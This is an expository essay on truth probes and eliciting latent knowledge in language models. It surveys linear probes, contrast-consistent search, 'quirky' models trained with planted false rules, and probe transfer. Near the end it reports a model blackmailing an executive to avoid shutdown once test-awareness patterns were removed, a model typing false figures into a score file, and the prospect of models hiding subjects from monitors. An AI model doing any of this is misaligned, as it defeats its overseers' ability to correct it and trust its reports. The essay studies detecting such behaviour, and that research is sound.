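A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts something about the text it is processing. Most truth probes are linear. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model, the probe gives

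$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction, and statements that lie further along it get a higher probability of being true. The researchers leave the model itself unchanged.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with three Llama 2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Adding the direction to a model's activations made it treat false statements as true, and subtracting it made the model treat true statements as false, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

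They also checked that the direction did not just track how probable the text was. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, except when they contain "not". For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why training on text might produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model predicts the next words better if it tracks which kind it is reading. A tiny model trained on artificial data of this sort first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. If real models learn this way, the direction may be less reliable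 where careful writers share a mistake, because false statements would then appear among true ones.

Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly. They compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y". In the 7-billion-parameter model, activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two forms. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction.

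The improvement looks smaller in the published transfer results for the same models, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares with a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was right 7% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier scored 0%, so both probes beat it. But the smaller model's probe labeled nearly all the new statements wrong, as it would if it detected whether the first number was bigger, and the larger model's probe was close to chance.

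Marks and Tegmark expected that training on statements together with their opposites would help, because a misleading feature would then no longer match the labels. This requires people to know which opposites to include. They also tested statements from earlier work, some of them ambiguous or controversial. But the true-or-false datasets they built contain only uncontroversial statements that the models very probably understand, so a human simulator and a direct translator would give the same answers on nearly all of them.

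### Finding truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Collin Burns later led the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier. The method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and "No", then searches for a probe whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two texts minimise

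$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always giving 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets, excluding a model that had trained on most of them, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own preferred answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels averaged 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's internals can stay accurate when its answers become less accurate.

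Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that the loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. This proves only that such probes exist, and they then ran experiments to see which probes the method finds.

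They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied CCS and two other label-free methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them instead detected which word had been added. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

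The Alice result resembles the human simulator, even though no human labels pushed the probe towards it. Representing what various people believe helps a model predict text, and those beliefs are also self-consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. They admit that the probe may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, not Alice's views.

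Burns suggested that a model probably contains few features that behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model trained on internet text could usefully represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, but people lack such labels when a system knows more than they do.

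### Models with a planted falsehood

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the kind of test needed in the diamond example, using models trained to give false answers in a known way. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a false rule when "Bob" appeared. On addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 68 as false. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 models.

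The hardest test trained a probe only on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. It copies the position of an overseer who has reliable labels for simple cases and wants the truth about difficult ones where the model's answers are false. The researchers measured the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

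Here the reference values come from probes that learned Bob's false labels, which averaged 0.53, and probes that learned Alice's correct ones, which averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. A separate detector, which flagged unusual patterns in the activations without seeing any false examples, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

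Recovery also rose with the ability of the base model. Of the results on probes, this one supports premise 5 most directly, because the gain is in recovering the truth where the model's answers are wrong.

The probes' results depended on choices that an overseer would have to get right. Probes reading a model's middle layers tended to track the truth, but those reading later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model would output. The researchers chose the layer with a rule that used only the easy questions, which an overseer could also do. CCS, an unsupervised method, recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it learned from unlabelled examples of every kind, including Bob's hard ones, even though people would most want to use it the second way.

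The falsehoods were also lightly trained. Each model learned the truth first, and a short round of extra training then attached a false rule to one name. Most of the experiments changed only a small part of each model, and recovery by the best method fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers retrained all the weights instead. A system that had learned to mislead over long training, on tasks where misleading was rewarded, might store the truth differently. The "hard" questions are also within human reach, since they are the hardest quarter of a dataset that has an answer key.

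### Facts that models hold but do not state

Models can also fail to express what they know when nobody has trained them to hide it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. A question with two right and five wrong answers has ten pairs, so a scoring method that orders eight correctly gives a share of 0.8. Researchers can score the answers with external signals, such as the probability of an answer's words or P(True), or with a probe on the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe orders more pairs correctly than every external signal does.

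Researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best outside signal (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

Part of the gap may come from training, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions from the same four subjects, while the outside signals had no training. Three models of similar size can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale, and the difference between Gemma and Llama suggests that features other than size matter a lot.

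On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer from their dataset to the sampled answers. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it, which suggests the model knew facts that repeated sampling did not bring out. But the probe could recognise the right answer only because the researchers had supplied it. On a question that no person can answer and the model never answers correctly, the probe would have no right answer to pick out.

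### Probes on harder and less familiar questions

Studies from 2026 test the step that a superhuman system would require, from the questions that trained a probe to questions of another kind.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) orders factual tasks by difficulty, from simple statements about cities to statements that may require counting the cities in a list. Probes transferred well among the simple tasks but poorly to the harder ones under all five prompts tested. A probe trained on the easiest of the harder tasks separated true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC near 1), so the model did contain the information that probes trained on simpler tasks failed to detect.

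How well probes transfer to harder exams depends on the model. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes trained on MMLU reached 67.8% accuracy on the harder GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS (chance is 25%). Extra training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. The study uses these probes to compare a model's beliefs with its written reasoning, so high accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth.

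Probes that predict whether a model's own answer is right are the closest internal counterpart to P(True). *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained such probes on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probes performed worse on new datasets, and worse still when the task also changed, for example from answering questions to verifying claims. Probes on raw activations had the clearest lead on familiar data, but that lead narrowed sharply on unfamiliar data. Simpler summaries, such as how much probability the model gave to its top few words, held up better. The probes that perform best on familiar data may therefore be a poor choice for unfamiliar data.

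A change in the motive for a falsehood may matter as much as a change in difficulty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear, and a second type that the paper calls "expectation-inverted". A probe trained on that second type had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. Reversing its output would have given about 0.72, but an overseer without labels would have no reason to reverse it.

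An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed in a similar way, so an almost ninefold increase in size did not fix the problem. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training separates the two inside the model. Premise 3 therefore affects probes as well as reports.

The paper also reports that probes trained on every type at once scored highly on all of them. This favours probes, because it shows that the model does have directions that track truth across the whole set. The difficulty is finding such a direction without examples of each way a model might mislead.

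### Words a model is ready to say

Truth probes answer a question that researchers choose in advance. A method that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead lists words that a model's activations make it ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ alters the model's final layer, $h_{\text{final}}$, at the same position and later ones. They then averaged this effect over 1,000 passages:

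$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations at one point in a text, then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into word probabilities, produces a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the model could put into words in many situations, not just what it is about to write.

The method works partly as a test of a model's reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was high on the list before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model reported rugby. They then split the model's representations of concepts into the part that this method captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five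 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

This helps explain why models report so little of what they compute, and it gives auditors something to inspect. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "leverage" and "threat" were on the list as it read the emails, and so were "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it did in 13 after the researchers removed the patterns for words about tests and simulations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" was on the list while it typed the false figures.

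One control experiment is less reassuring for latent knowledge, because Sonnet 4.5 used information that the method did not show. The model read a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When asked to predict that word, it chose one that fitted, but "past" did not appear on the method's list. When asked instead about the time of the events, it read the same passage and "past" did appear. The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking would show up, and suggest that a well-practised bad behaviour might not.

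The basic method also lists only single words or word pieces from the model's vocabulary. That is a practical limit for now, since the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. But a superhuman system could rely on a concept for which people have no phrase, and the list would then show the nearest familiar words or nothing useful. In that case, the method would face the ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues described.

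In this work, models told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence often had words such as "orange" on the list, and larger models tended to succeed at this kind of task more often. When models were told to ignore a subject, it appeared on the list less often, but still more often than if nobody had mentioned it. Better control over these representations would make a model easier to question, but could also make it better at hiding a subject.

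### What a trend in probe quality would have to show

Probe accuracy that rises with model size would not be enough to justify using probes on a superhuman system, for the same reason that rising P(True) scores are not. Probes have to be scored on questions that the people or models supplying the labels get wrong. Researchers can arrange this by using a weak labeller in place of people and holding back the correct answers for the final measurement, as the weak-to-strong experiments did for accuracy.

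The relevant trend is then how much truth a probe recovers as the gap between labeller and model widens. If probes recovered 75% of the available gain whether the model was slightly or vastly better than its labeller, there would be some basis for extrapolating to superhuman systems. If recovery fell from 75% to 60% to 40% as the gap widened, the forecast for those systems would be poor, even though a larger model might still look better than a smaller one at any fixed gap. Mallen and colleagues found that recovery improved with model ability on a fixed split between easy and hard questions, but only up to 12 billion parameters. The 2026 results on harder factual tasks suggest that a probe can fail on difficult questions even when the model has the information.

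The falsehoods would have to vary too. A probe would need to work on kinds of deception that were not in its training data, with its layer and direction chosen beforehand, because an overseer can't tune it on lies that nobody has identified.

Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe no more accurate than a model's own answers is still useful if it makes different mistakes. If a model's reports miss 20% of the flaws in its code and a probe misses 30%, and the misses are independent, only 6% of the flaws escape both. Even a probe known to favor sycophantic answers could help find software flaws. Mallen and colleagues suggest training a probe on code whose security people can judge, then applying it to harder code.

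Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether it will be harder to get labels for superhuman systems or to identify knowledge without them. The defence that probes and people make independent mistakes also depends on doing one or the other. If a probe has learned to predict what a person would conclude, it will miss the same flaws that people miss, and measuring that overlap requires someone to know about the flaws.
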